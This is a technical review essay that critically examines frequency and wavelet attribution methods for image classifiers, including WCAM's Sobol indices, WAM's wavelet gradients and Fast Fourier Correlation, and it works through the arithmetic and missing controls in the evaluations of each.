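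### Sobol indices

A feature's Sobol index is its share of the variance in an output. In the example of the zebra classifier that can use either of two frequency bands, a random mask might keep or remove each band with equal probability. The output is 0.1 when the mask removes both bands and 0.9 otherwise, so its variance across the four equally likely masks is 0.12. The output averages 0.5 when the mask removes the low band and 0.9 when it keeps it. These two averages have a variance of 0.04, so the low band's own index is 0.04/0.12, or one third. The high band has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, since the effect of one band depends on whether the other is present.

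WCAM reports total indices, which add to a region's own share every interaction that involves it. If f is the classifier's output and mₖ the mask value of region k, the total index is

S(k) = E[Var(f | all mask values except mₖ)] / Var(f)

The total index of region k measures how much the output varies as region k changes while the other regions stay fixed, averaged over the possible settings of those regions. Each band in the example has a total index of 2/3. These add up to 4/3 because each includes the interaction between the bands, so total indices are not shares of the class score. A classifier that needs both bands would get the same indices, a weakness Sobol indices share with Shapley values.

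Variance also ignores whether a region raises or lowers the score. If keeping region A raises the score by 3 and keeping region B raises it by 1, their indices are 9/10 and 1/10, and these would not change if B lowered the score by 1 instead. Because the effects are squared, one region with an effect of 4 counts as much as sixteen regions with an effect of 1 each, although the sixteen together change the score four times as much. This matters when users add up the indices at each scale, because an image has far more fine coefficients than coarse ones.

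### 6,288 classifications for one image

WCAM divides the wavelet transform of a 224-by-224 image into a 28-by-28 grid of K = 784 regions, each containing 8 by 8 coefficients. The finest scale takes up 588 of these regions. Each region covers 16 by 16 image pixels at the finest scale and 32 by 32 at the next. The grid fits only these two scales exactly. At the third, some regions straddle the border between two orientations, so their scores mix, for example, vertical and horizontal detail.

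To estimate the indices, Kasmi and colleagues draw two lists of N masks each, A and B, from a sequence that covers the range of possible values more evenly than ordinary random numbers. For each region k they make a third list, C, by copying A and replacing only the values for region k with those from B. The total index is then approximately

Ŝ(k) = (1/2N) Σⱼ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ)]² / V̂

where V̂ is the variance of the outputs for the masks in A. The classifier must process N images for A, N for B and N for each of the K regions, or N(K + 2) in total. Kasmi and colleagues use N = 8 because larger values hardly changed the maps in their examples. That makes 6,288 images per explanation, and they name the computation as the method's main limitation. Each index still rests on only eight squared differences. Sums over a whole scale should be more reliable than the score of any one region.

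In their example of a fox, the ear mattered at the two finest scales. They interpret the finest as the ear's fur and the next as its outline. The hind leg mattered only at a coarser scale of 4 to 8 pixels.

Kasmi and colleagues tested WCAM on 100 ImageNet photographs with μFidelity, the correlation between attributions and the fall in the class probability when features are removed. WCAM scored highest on three of four networks, at 0.19 to 0.20. But when they summed the indices across scales at each location to make an ordinary heatmap, the scores fell to between −0.04 and 0.02. They say that this heatmap performs similarly to other methods, although it scored lowest on three of the four networks. They think WCAM has an advantage because it identifies coarse scales as essential. That is probably right, but it makes the advantage less impressive. Removing coarse coefficients destroys a picture's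 overall brightness and layout, so a map that always ranked them first, without using the classifier, might also do well.

They also compared the scales that a network used for different images. For each of 20 ImageNet classes, they added up the indices by scale and orientation in 50 images and measured how much the resulting profiles differed. The profiles of two images from the same class differed about as much as those of two random ImageNet images. Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the network does not necessarily rely on the same factors each time it recognises a class. However, an animal's stripes move to a coarser scale when the photographer steps closer, so a network that always relied on stripes would also have inconsistent profiles. Repeating the comparison on photographs cropped to make the objects the same size would help separate the two explanations.

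### A detector of rooftop solar panels

Scale is easier to interpret in aerial images because each pixel covers a known distance on the ground. At 0.2 metres per pixel, the finest wavelet scale describes details of 0.2 to 0.4 metres. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2025), in *Space-scale exploration of the poor reliability of deep learning models*, used this property to study a detector of rooftop solar panels. Grid operators need registers of these panels, but a detector trained on one provider's images often fails on another's.

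The team trained a ResNet-50 to detect panels in Google images of France, reduced to 0.2 metres per pixel. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of panels found with the share of reported panels that are real. It scored 0.98 on new Google images from France and on images from neighbouring countries, and 0.89 on images with twice the resolution. On images from IGN, the French mapping agency, it scored 0.46 and found 32 percent of the panels, down from 99 percent. The IGN images had the same resolution as the training images and showed the same installations, so the drop must have come from how the images were taken or processed.

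Ordinary heatmaps did not help much. The preprint *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, did not focus on any particular region when the detector missed a panel.

Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the detector relied on noisy detail at the finest scales and on coarse structures, larger than 8 pixels or 1.6 metres, that look different in the two sets of images. They base part of this conclusion on a second classifier, which uses the scattering transform to extract features with fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones. It scored 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images. They infer that clean features at the two-pixel scale transfer well between providers but do not distinguish panels well, so the ResNet-50 must have used something else. The printed results are too inconsistent to support this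 inference. For Google images, the paper lists 89 percent of panels as found and 48 percent as missed, but these figures should add up to 100. Even with correct figures, the ResNet-50 could have used the same scale in a different way.

The evidence for coarse scales is more direct. Across 4,321 pairs of images, the detector's output changed more when the two versions looked less alike at scales above 8 pixels. One measure of similarity had a correlation of −0.41 with the change in output and accounted for about 17 percent of its variation, while another accounted for only about 6 percent. Two images that differ at coarse scales may well differ at fine ones too, so the correlation does not prove that the coarse differences caused the errors.

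In an example from WCAM, the detector found a panel in the Google image but missed it in the IGN image. The coarsest coefficients were important in both versions, but in the IGN image importance also spread to details of 2 to 8 pixels and to objects beside the panel. The WAM paper adapts another example, from *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing* (2023), in which the detector found a panel in the original image, apparently by relying on fine noise, but missed it in a cleaner one. One could test this explanation by adding similar noise to the cleaner image and checking whether the detector finds the panel again.

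The reverse experiment fits the noise explanation. A detector trained on IGN images, which contain less fine detail, scored 0.91 on the reduced Google images, so it transferred much better than the Google-trained detector.

### Blur and missing coefficients

Kasmi and colleagues blurred the training images to make the detector less dependent on fine detail. In another version they also set a random 20 percent of the wavelet coefficients to zero, across all scales, so the network could not depend on any one of them. Except in the last row, the table shows results on IGN images for detectors trained on Google images.

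| Training | F1 | Panels found | Images without panels correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 0.44 | 30% | 96% |
| RandAugment (general-purpose image changes) | 0.51 | 37% | 94% |
| Blur | 0.74 | 98% | 49% |
| Blur and missing coefficients | 0.58 | 47% | 87% |
| Trained on IGN images | 0.88 | 96% | 82% |

Kasmi and colleagues recommend the combination because blur alone caused false alarms in half of the images without panels. (They write that blur lowered recall, the share of panels found, to 0.6, but their table gives a recall of 0.98, and 0.6 fits precision, the share of reported panels that are real.) With the combined treatment, the detector did better than with no treatment but still missed more than half of the panels.

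Much of the difference between the rows is also a trade-off between missed panels and false alarms. The average of the last two columns is 63 percent without treatment, 65.5 with RandAugment, 67 with the combination and 73.5 with blur alone. A user can make a similar trade-off without retraining by changing the probability threshold at which the detector reports a panel. Comparing the treatments across all thresholds would show more clearly which one gave the network better features.

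The success of blurring does not confirm exactly which scale caused the problem. Kasmi and colleagues chose the blur by eye and describe it as removing details of 0.1 to 0.2 metres, but images at 0.2 metres per pixel contain no details that small. The blur has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. At the training resolution, it leaves less than 1 percent of the strength of a wave that repeats every four pixels, and about 29 percent of one that repeats every eight. It therefore removes almost all of the finest scale and most of the next one. Training separate detectors, each without the first, second or third scale, would locate the problem more precisely.

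### Gradients through the inverse wavelet transform

WAM, the Wavelet Attribution Method that Kasmi and colleagues introduced in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, replaces the thousands of masks with gradients. It computes the wavelet coefficients z of an image, turns them back into pixels with the inverse transform W⁻¹, and runs the classifier. Software then differentiates the class score f with respect to the coefficients:

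γ(z) = |∂f(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂z|

Such raw gradients are noisy at fine scales. The smoothed version, WAM-SG, adds random noise to the pixels of several copies of the image and averages the gradients. The integrated version, WAM-IG, applies integrated gradients to the coefficients, multiplying each coefficient's difference from its baseline value by its average gradient along the path between the two. The paper's claim of a single backward pass through the network holds only for the raw gradient, since WAM-SG needs one pass for each noisy copy and WAM-IG needs one for each step on the path.

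Kasmi and colleagues recommend WAM-SG for finding the important places within each scale and WAM-IG for comparing scales. WAM-SG measures the class score's sensitivity to each coefficient, while WAM-IG divides the score among the coefficients. Most of the difference arises because WAM-IG multiplies by the coefficient, and photographs have much larger coefficients at coarse scales. For example, if a coarse coefficient of 100 has a gradient of 0.01 and a fine coefficient of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2, the gradient alone scores the fine coefficient twenty times higher. After multiplication, the contributions are 1 and 0.1, so the coarse coefficient scores ten times higher.

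For an orthonormal wavelet such as Haar, the change of basis applies to the gradient for every noisy copy of the image, so WAM-SG contains the same information as SmoothGrad, the corresponding pixel method. Anyone who has the signed SmoothGrad map can compute WAM-SG without running the classifier again.

### The ImageNet benchmark

This equivalence affects how to interpret WAM's main test, which used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The table gives Kasmi and colleagues' reported values. Faithfulness is again insertion minus deletion.

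| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| GradCAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 |
| Saliency map | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| WAM-IG | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.370 |
| WAM-SG | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.350 |

The last two rows contain an error. Based on the printed insertion and deletion scores, faithfulness should be 0.398 for WAM-IG and 0.322 for WAM-SG. Swapping the two insertion scores makes both rows correct, and a larger table in the paper's appendix lists them that way. WAM-SG therefore has the better insertion score and WAM-IG the better deletion score.

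The same pattern holds on all four networks in the larger table. The table contradicts the main text's general statement that WAM-IG outperforms WAM-SG. Mean faithfulness was 0.373 for WAM-IG and 0.386 for WAM-SG, which was clearly ahead on a ResNet. Neither version led on μFidelity, where WAM-SG averaged 0.213 and WAM-IG 0.171, compared with 0.228 for ordinary integrated gradients. Another table swaps the labels of the two versions and lists a μFidelity of 1.151 for a competing method, which is impossible because μFidelity is a correlation.

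These slips do not cast doubt on WAM's large lead in faithfulness, but the choice of features does. For WAM, Kasmi and colleagues insert and delete wavelet coefficients, while the pixel methods rank pixels. SmoothGrad and WAM-SG contain essentially the same information about the network, yet their faithfulness scores are 0.010 and 0.350 respectively. The gap must come mostly from the features, since a few coarse coefficients produce a recognisable blurred photograph and a few scattered pixels do not. As with CartoonX, the evaluation lacks a control that ranks coefficients by size alone, as image compression does. This control is especially relevant to WAM-IG, whose scores include the size of each coefficient as a factor.

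The pixel methods also scored suspiciously low. A random ranking gets the same insertion and deletion scores on average, because one process is the other in reverse. The zero for integrated gradients therefore means its ranking was no better than chance. In the earlier WCAM tests, integrated gradients scored 0.147 on insertion and 0.069 on deletion for an EfficientNet, and Muzellec and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.24 for a ResNet-50. Some variation is normal because the networks and settings differed, but a chance-level result suggests a problem with the baseline methods or the way the test ranked their pixels.

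The Pointing Game tests attribution maps without inserting or deleting anything. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on the named object. On 1,456 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with labelled objects, WAM-SG hit the object 60.6 percent of the time with a ResNet, compared with 47.6 percent for GradCAM and 42.9 percent for SmoothGrad. This is better evidence that WAM can locate objects. However, the comparison needs checking, because GradCAM and its variant GradCAM++ have identical scores on all four networks in this test, although they performed differently in the other tests.

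### Identical scores for every mother wavelet

Kasmi and colleagues repeated the insertion and deletion tests on a ResNet with Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets. WAM-IG scored 0.422 on insertion and 0.078 on deletion with all three, and the team reports that the scores agree to the eighth decimal place. They take this as evidence that the explanations do not depend on the mother wavelet.

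Such close agreement is hard to explain if the test really inserts wavelet coefficients. All the coefficients reproduce the photograph exactly, whichever wavelet is used, but the first few hundred do not. A partial Haar reconstruction consists of square blocks, while a partial Daubechies reconstruction is smoother. A network would almost certainly give these pictures slightly different probabilities, and the insertion score is an average of many such probabilities.

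The scores would also be unlikely to match if the test first converted the attributions into a pixel heatmap, because the integrated attributions themselves depend on the wavelet. In the paper's pictures, Haar attributions emphasise edges, while Daubechies attributions show more texture. The scores may have matched because the evaluation program used the same wavelet every time, whatever the user selected. The audio scores did vary slightly between wavelets, so the setting must have had an effect in at least that part of the program. Until someone repeats the image test, its results are not reliable evidence about the choice of wavelet.

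The paper calls Haar its baseline wavelet, although its condition for completeness is stricter than necessary and excludes Haar. Users can check completeness by summing the attributions and comparing the total with the change in class score from the baseline input to the image.

### Scale profiles of robust networks

Adding up the attributions at each scale shows how much a network relies on that scale. Using WCAM, Kasmi and colleagues compared networks with standard training, adversarial training, and training on altered images meant to make them more robust. The two robust groups relied more on coarse scales than the standard networks did. WAM-IG attributions, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, showed the same difference between an ordinary ResNet and three adversarially trained ones.

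This agrees with the results from adding waves and from Shapley values, in which adversarial training reduced the influence of high frequencies. The agreement is reassuring because the methods work differently. Comparing networks also avoids some of WAM-IG's weaknesses. All four networks belong to the same family and process the same photographs, so large coarse coefficients cannot explain the difference between their profiles. These coefficients do affect each network's profile, so a single profile is hard to interpret on its own.

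Kasmi and colleagues normalise the attributions of each image, so a profile shows how much the classifier relies on each scale relative to the others, not the scale's total effect. If the attributions are summed with their signs, positive and negative values within a scale can also cancel, as in the averages of Chen and colleagues.

Kasmi and colleagues go further and suggest that WAM can evaluate a model's robustness. Four networks whose robustness was already known cannot establish that, particularly since three had closely related training. A coarse profile could also be misleading, since the adversarially trained network that Yin and colleagues tested did worse on foggy images than the standard one. The profile might help predict robustness to fine noise, but users would first need to test it on networks trained in many ways.

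The WAM paper also looks for reliance on texture by fitting sparse masks to the coefficients, much as CartoonX does. The masks removed up to 90 percent of the coefficients while the class score stayed the same or rose, and the resulting images mainly showed texture and edges. Sparsity alone is weak evidence of reliance on texture, because image compression can often discard 90 percent of a photograph's wavelet coefficients with little visible change. The printed formula for fitting the masks is wrong, since it minimises the class score that the mask is supposed to preserve.

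### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Kasmi and colleagues tested whether WAM maps do, using a ResNet-18 and resetting the weights of more and more layers to their initial values. After each step they measured the correlation between the new WAM map and the original, averaged over 1,000 photographs. The correlation fell significantly for both versions, though less for WAM-IG, so WAM depends on the network's weights.

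They randomized the layers in order from the image to the output, although they describe the usual test as starting at the output layer. Their order makes the test easier to pass. Once the first layer has random weights, every later layer receives meaningless input, so even an explanation that ignored the later layers would change at once. Starting at the output would show whether WAM depends on the layers that combine features into a class.

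Kasmi and colleagues say WAM-IG changes less because it mostly reflects how importance is distributed across scales, and even untrained networks favour coarse scales. But the photograph's wavelet coefficients are a simpler explanation. WAM-IG multiplies each averaged gradient by one of these coefficients, which stay the same when the weights change. If a coarse coefficient is 200 times as large as a fine one, random changes in the gradients will rarely reverse the order of their scores.

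The results for WAM-SG support this second explanation. If the gradients of untrained networks were strongly biased toward coarse scales, WAM-SG, which consists of gradients alone, should also have preserved that bias, but it changed more. Muzellec and colleagues also found that pooling layers add high-frequency power to the gradient of a network with random weights, which counteracts such a bias.

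Measuring the correlation separately within each scale would reduce the influence of the large coarse coefficients. It would also help to compare the original WAM-IG map with a map of coefficient sizes alone, which does not depend on the network. If these two maps correlate as strongly as the original map and the map from the randomised network do, the remaining similarity comes from the photograph.

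## Fast Fourier Correlation: ranking single Fourier coefficients

The tests of CartoonX and WAM lacked a control that ranks coefficients by size alone, without using the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues include this control in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, where they test Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), a method that scores each Fourier coefficient of an image. In some of these tests, ranking by size does almost as well as FFC, which the formula for the FFC score helps explain.

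### From a gradient step to a score

FFC keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image by gradient descent to reduce a loss that measures how far the network's output is from a target output. Liu and colleagues call the changed image the "expected signal" and describe the procedure in terms of control theory, with the loss as the controller. They assume that the change strengthens the waves the network needs and weakens or distorts the rest. FFC therefore takes the Fourier transform of the original and changed images and scores each coefficient by how well its two values agree.

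If F is a coefficient of the original image and F′ the same coefficient of the changed one, the score is

A = 2 Re(F · conj F′) / |F| − |F|

where conj flips the sign of the imaginary part and Re keeps only the real part. Without the factor 2, the fraction is the length of F′ measured along the direction of F, so it equals |F| when the coefficient has not changed.

One gradient step turns the image x into x − lr·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and lr is the learning rate, or step size. Because the Fourier transform is linear, F′ = F − lr·G, where G is the matching coefficient of g. Substituting this gives

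Re(F · conj F′) = |F|² − lr·Re(F · conj G)

A = 2|F| − 2 lr·Re(F · conj G)/|F| − |F| = |F| − 2 lr·Re(F · conj G)/|F|

The score is therefore the sum of an energy term, |F|, and a gradient term, and only the gradient term depends on the network. With several steps, the sum of the gradients from all steps replaces G. Liu and colleagues use five steps, but report that one step comes within 4 percent of the result for 50 steps on their main test. The one-step formula should therefore describe the method well.

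### Size plus sensitivity

The gradient term is positive when strengthening a wave would lower the loss. It measures sensitivity, and input times gradient would multiply it by |F| to get the coefficient's contribution. FFC adds |F| instead, so a large coefficient can score highly even if it has no effect on the network's output.

Liu and colleagues say they subtract |F| to reduce the effect of differences in size between coefficients. But because the fraction is multiplied by 2, the subtraction removes only half of the energy term. Without that factor, the subtraction would cancel the energy term and leave only the gradient term. The 2 may account for each coefficient's mirror image, but then the subtracted |F| should be doubled too.

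The stripe detector illustrates the effect of the remaining energy term. Suppose the detector converts its uncapped score s into a probability of "striped", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the loss is −log p. The detector ignores the constant wave, so that wave's gradient term is always zero. The table gives the FFC scores after one step with a learning rate of 1,000, the value Liu and colleagues chose.

| Image | Probability of "striped" | FFC score of constant wave | FFC score of alternating wave |
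|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 5, 3) | 0.982 | 8 | 73.9 |
| (7, 1, 7, 1) | 0.999994 | 8 | 6.02 |

The second image has stronger stripes, yet FFC ranks its overall brightness above them. The gradient of this loss is proportional to 1 − p, so it almost vanishes when the detector is very confident, and the energy term then determines the ranking. The same can happen in any network trained with cross-entropy loss. With the same learning rate, FFC can therefore rank coefficients mostly by sensitivity when a prediction is uncertain and mostly by size when it is confident.

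Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.1 to 10,000 and found that performance rose rapidly as the rate increased. Under the formula, a very small rate ranks coefficients by size alone, so the rise is good evidence that the gradient adds useful information. The rise is harder to reconcile with their claim that FFC is not very sensitive to its parameters. They also chose the rate using the same measure they later used to compare FFC with other methods.

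The gradient term can also be zero when the network is sensitive to the coefficient. The term equals −2 lr·|G|·cos θ, where θ is the phase difference between F and G. At 90 degrees it is zero, because to first order the gradient step shifts the wave's crests without changing its amplitude. The score therefore misses the network's sensitivity to where the crests fall, which may be large because their positions determine where edges appear.

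FFC has a large speed advantage. With one step, it took 0.071 seconds for 128 images on a ResNet-50, while SmoothGrad took 8.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues estimate that computing Shapley values for single coefficients would take years for some datasets.

### How few coefficients preserve a decision

When Liu and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 4 percent of the coefficients and set the rest to zero, a vision transformer still predicted its original top class for 80 percent of ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 needed 15 percent of the coefficients to reach the same rate. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coefficients, so these shares are about 6,000 and 22,600 coefficients.

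The same group used a different score in an April 2025 paper. *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the Fourier transform of the input-times-gradient pixel map and subtracted the coefficient's size, |F|, from the magnitude of the result. With that score, the transformer needed 8 percent of the coefficients. A coefficient's size lowers its 2025 score but raises its FFC score, so the energy term may account for some of the improvement, though the rest of the formula changed too.

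Liu and colleagues also deleted coefficients from the lowest score upwards. The network's confidence in its original class rose above its value for the full image, and was still about equal to that value after they deleted 90 percent of the coefficients. None of the pixel methods produced such a rise. They conclude that the low-scoring coefficients are noise that interferes with the network's classification.

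The rise is roughly what the formula predicts. The lowest scores go to small coefficients that would increase the loss if strengthened, so weakening them should lower the loss, at least for small changes. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that some frequencies push a network away from the correct class. But Liu and colleagues note that confidence in some other classes also rose, so the deleted coefficients did more than suppress confidence in the correct class.

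In another test, each class had its own planted signal, so the correct explanation was known beforehand. A small network learned to tell the classes apart with random noise added to the signals. The top-scoring coefficient matched the planted signal more than 90 percent of the time, even when the noise had a variance of 5 and the signal's values ranged only from −1.8 to 1.8.

This test is less demanding than it sounds if the planted signal is a single wave, as the use of one top coefficient suggests. Noise of this kind spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, while a wave concentrates its energy in one coefficient and its mirror image. In a signal of 100 values, a wave with amplitude 1.8 has a coefficient of 9, while the noise coefficients are typically around 2.2. Picking the largest coefficient would therefore usually find the planted wave without using the network. A harder test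 would add a second, stronger wave that is the same in every class, which FFC should not choose even though it has the largest coefficient.

### The ranking by size alone

The main test, a version of insertion minus deletion, measures the gap between the curve for deleting the least important features first and the curve for deleting the most important first. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and VGG16. Full-Grad, the best pixel method on both networks, combines the input gradient with gradients from inside the network.

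| Ranking | Features deleted | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFC | Fourier coefficients | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Size of coefficient | Fourier coefficients | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Frequency | Fourier coefficients | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Full-Grad heatmap, transformed | Fourier coefficients | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Input times gradient heatmap, transformed | Fourier coefficients | 2.34 | 2.13 |
| Full-Grad | Pixels | 2.87 | 3.00 |

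FFC beats the size ranking by 4 percent on the ResNet and 8 percent on VGG16. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that energy cannot explain their results. The gradient term does seem to add something, but on the ResNet the size ranking accounts for 93 percent of FFC's lead over Full-Grad, and on VGG16 for 87 percent. Most of that lead therefore requires no information about the network. (Comparing deletion scores for pixels and Fourier coefficients raises problems of its own.)

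The table does not show how much the gradient alone adds. The transformed heatmaps are a poor substitute, because transforming a pixel map of input times gradient does not give each Fourier coefficient's share. Liu and colleagues also list each of these baselines twice, with the Fourier transform and with its inverse. The two versions get identical scores on CIFAR-10, as expected, because both transforms of a real-valued heatmap have the same magnitudes up to a constant factor. The gradient term alone and the coefficient's true share, −Re(F · conj G), would be a more informative pair of baselines.

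Ranking coefficients by size also corrected mistakes about as well as FFC. For each misclassified ImageNet image, Liu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked coefficients, starting with one in 10,000 and increasing in ten steps to one in 1,000, and stopped as soon as the network gave the right answer. FFC corrected 25 to 28 percent of the mistakes, which was not significantly different from the result for size. Ranking by frequency corrected 20 to 22 percent, and random deletion corrected 3 percent.

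The energy term could also explain why high-scoring coefficients tended to occupy the same positions in different images of a class, while high-scoring pixels did not. Liu and colleagues infer from this pattern that the features networks use are more orderly in the frequency domain. But nearly all natural photographs have their largest coefficients at low frequencies, so ranking coefficients by size would also pick similar positions in each image.

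A further experiment on CIFAR-10 replaced 1 percent of an image's coefficients with coefficients from another class. For four of the ten classes, the swap made the network predict the other class in nearly 80 percent of cases. One percent is about 31 coefficients, which could include most of the large ones that determine a small picture's colours and layout. Swapping the 31 largest coefficients instead would show whether FFC had found anything more specific.

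The 4 percent result still shows that a vision transformer can keep most of its decisions with very few Fourier coefficients, but the largest coefficients might preserve them nearly as well. Learning what the transformer specifically needs would require comparing FFC's 4 percent with the largest 4 percent on the same images.

### Does a wave have a truer zero than a pixel?

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring Fourier coefficients. Testing whether a feature matters requires removing it, and they argue that this is possible for waves but not for pixels. A pixel set to any value, including black or grey, is still part of the input. The 2025 paper states that setting a pixel to zero adds a pulse to the signal. But an image is also a sum of orthogonal waves, and setting one wave's coefficient to zero removes that wave without changing the others. Liu and colleagues conclude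 that zero is a true baseline for waves, and that deletion tests are valid only in the frequency domain.

The worry about pixels is reasonable. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the observation that pixels cannot simply be removed and that blacking them out may introduce bias. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a network may base its prediction on the pattern of missing pixels instead of the remaining pixels.

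One-pixel images are orthogonal, just as waves are, so orthogonality does not set waves apart. Any image is a sum of one-pixel images, each with a single non-zero entry. For example, the image (5, 3, 5, 3) equals 5·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 3·(0, 1, 0, 0) + 5·(0, 0, 1, 0) + 3·(0, 0, 0, 1). Setting the first pixel to zero removes the first term and leaves the other three unchanged. This is equivalent to adding a pulse of −5, just as deleting the alternating wave is equivalent to adding the same wave with its sign flipped.

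Liu and colleagues object that blacking out a pixel does not truly remove it, because the pixel keeps its place in the list of numbers. Deleting a wave does not shorten the input either. After the alternating wave is deleted, the network still receives four numbers, (4, 4, 4, 4), and the list of Fourier coefficients still has four entries, with the deleted wave's coefficient set to zero.

Zero energy can also be informative. If a classifier detects blurred photographs by their lack of high frequencies, deleting those frequencies from a sharp photograph gives it strong evidence for "blurred", so zero is not a neutral value. Orthogonality does not prevent this, because it concerns how the waves combine into an image and not how a network responds to them.

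Other researchers have treated the baseline for frequencies as a choice. De Mijolla and colleagues fill in missing frequencies from other images, and Kechris and colleagues' version of integrated gradients can use the input with selected components filtered out as its baseline.

Liu and colleagues could best reply that zero has a more stable meaning for a wave than for a pixel. A pixel value of zero can mean black, white or average grey, depending on how the software encodes images. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* shifted the inputs by a constant and corrected for the shift inside the network, so the predictions stayed the same. The shift still changed the heatmaps from both input times gradient and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

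In the Fourier domain, adding a constant to every pixel changes only the constant wave. For every other wave, zero means that the image has no contrast at that frequency, whichever encoding the software uses. Multiplying every pixel by a constant doesn't change this either. This advantage doesn't depend on the claim that only waves are terms in a sum.

It has limits, though. The same paper shifts every input by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, again with a correction inside the network, and every integrated gradients baseline it tested failed. Such a shift would also move many Fourier coefficients away from their original zero point. Few people would add a checkerboard to their data, but some older networks subtract the average training image from each input, which changes some low-frequency coefficients.

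A second reply is that deleting waves often leaves a more natural picture than deleting pixels, though this depends on which waves are deleted. A photograph without its weakest waves looks almost unchanged, while one with scattered black pixels looks damaged. However, deleting a strong wave can leave visible stripes across the frame, and deleting the constant wave from (5, 3, 5, 3) gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which contains negative brightness values that no photograph can have. Whether a deletion test is fair to a network therefore depends on the images the test produces, not on the choice of basis alone.

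### The kite mistaken for a bustard

Liu and colleagues use a photograph of a kite, a bird of prey, to illustrate what Fourier coefficients can explain. A vision transformer classified it as a bustard, a large bird that lives on open ground. After they ranked the coefficients with FFC and deleted the top 15, about one in 10,000, the transformer correctly classified the bird as a kite.

Liu and colleagues turned the 15 deleted coefficients back into a picture, which had a yellowish background. Most kites in the dataset appear against blue sky, while bustards more often have yellow surroundings. They infer that the transformer had wrongly treated the yellow background as a feature of bustards. They also say that 15 pixels could never reveal so much, and that two pixel methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, gave conflicting explanations of the same photograph.

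The experiment shows that the network's prediction of "bustard" depended on these 15 coefficients, because setting them to zero changed the prediction to "kite". This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, which shows scores without testing them.

However, the coefficients may just describe the photograph's overall colour. In a real-valued image, every coefficient has the same FFC score as its mirror image, so the top-ranked coefficients come in pairs. The main exception is the constant wave, which is its own mirror image and occurs once in each of the three colour channels. Since 15 is odd, either the cut-off split a pair or the set included a coefficient without a partner. A constant wave is a likely candidate because its coefficient is often very large, and larger coefficients tend to get higher FFC scores. Three constant waves and six pairs would make 15.

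If the deleted coefficients included the constant waves, the deletion changed the average colour of the whole photograph, including the bird. The other waves also cover both the bird and the background, so the deletion cannot show which of the two misled the network. Recolouring only the background would separate their effects. The picture rebuilt from the deleted coefficients is also weak evidence, because a few large, slow waves from any photograph with a yellow background would probably look yellowish, regardless of what the network had used.

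The interpretation also depends on the loss target, which Liu and colleagues do not specify for this example. They assume that a large gradient term marks waves that supported the wrong answer, which would be true if the target was "bustard". If it was "kite", those waves would have supported the right answer, and deleting them should have made the mistake worse. In that case, the correction could have come from the energy term.

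They chose this photograph because deleting so few coefficients corrected its classification. For roughly three quarters of the misclassified images, deleting up to ten times as many coefficients did not help. The procedure also uses the true label to determine when to stop, so it cannot correct mistakes on new, unlabeled photographs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically studied how the coefficients FFC identifies relate to the causes of misclassification. If their explanation is right, the transformer should mistake kites for bustards more often against yellow backgrounds than against blue ones, and others could test this.

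## Whether these methods find what pixel heatmaps miss

When a network mistook a kite for a bustard, a pixel heatmap could have marked the background, but it could not have shown whether colour, texture or an edge there caused the mistake. Researchers developed frequency and wavelet attributions partly to show this. The scores can do so only if a frequency or scale corresponds to something a person would recognise in a picture, such as texture or shape, which is often not the case.

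### Fine detail and texture

A high score at fine scales may reflect reliance on an outline rather than on texture. Two simple images illustrate this. One shows a white paper cat on a dark table, which has an outline but no texture. The other is a close-up of a giraffe's coat, with pale and dark patches filling the frame. A row of eight pixels crossing the cat's outline might have the values (6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2), and a row across the coat might have the values (6, 6, 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2).

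An outline detector that computes x₃ − x₄ scores 4 on the cat. In the Haar basis, input times gradient assigns all 4 to a single coefficient at the finest scale. A texture detector that adds the pale pixels of the giraffe row and subtracts the dark ones scores 16, and input times gradient assigns all 16 to the second-finest scale. Someone who equates fine scales with texture and coarser ones with shape would mistake the outline detector for a texture detector and the texture detector for a shape detector.

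The attribution can also move to a different scale even if the detector's strategy stays the same. Suppose the cat moves one pixel to the right, making the row (6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2), and the detector follows the outline and computes x₄ − x₅, as a convolutional network would. The score is still 4, but the Haar attribution now assigns all of it to the coarsest coefficient, which compares the left half of the row with the right. This happens because Haar wavelets sit at fixed positions, and the outline now falls on a boundary between the finer ones. Smoother wavelets make such jumps less abrupt, and averaging the attributions over several shifted copies of the image would also help.

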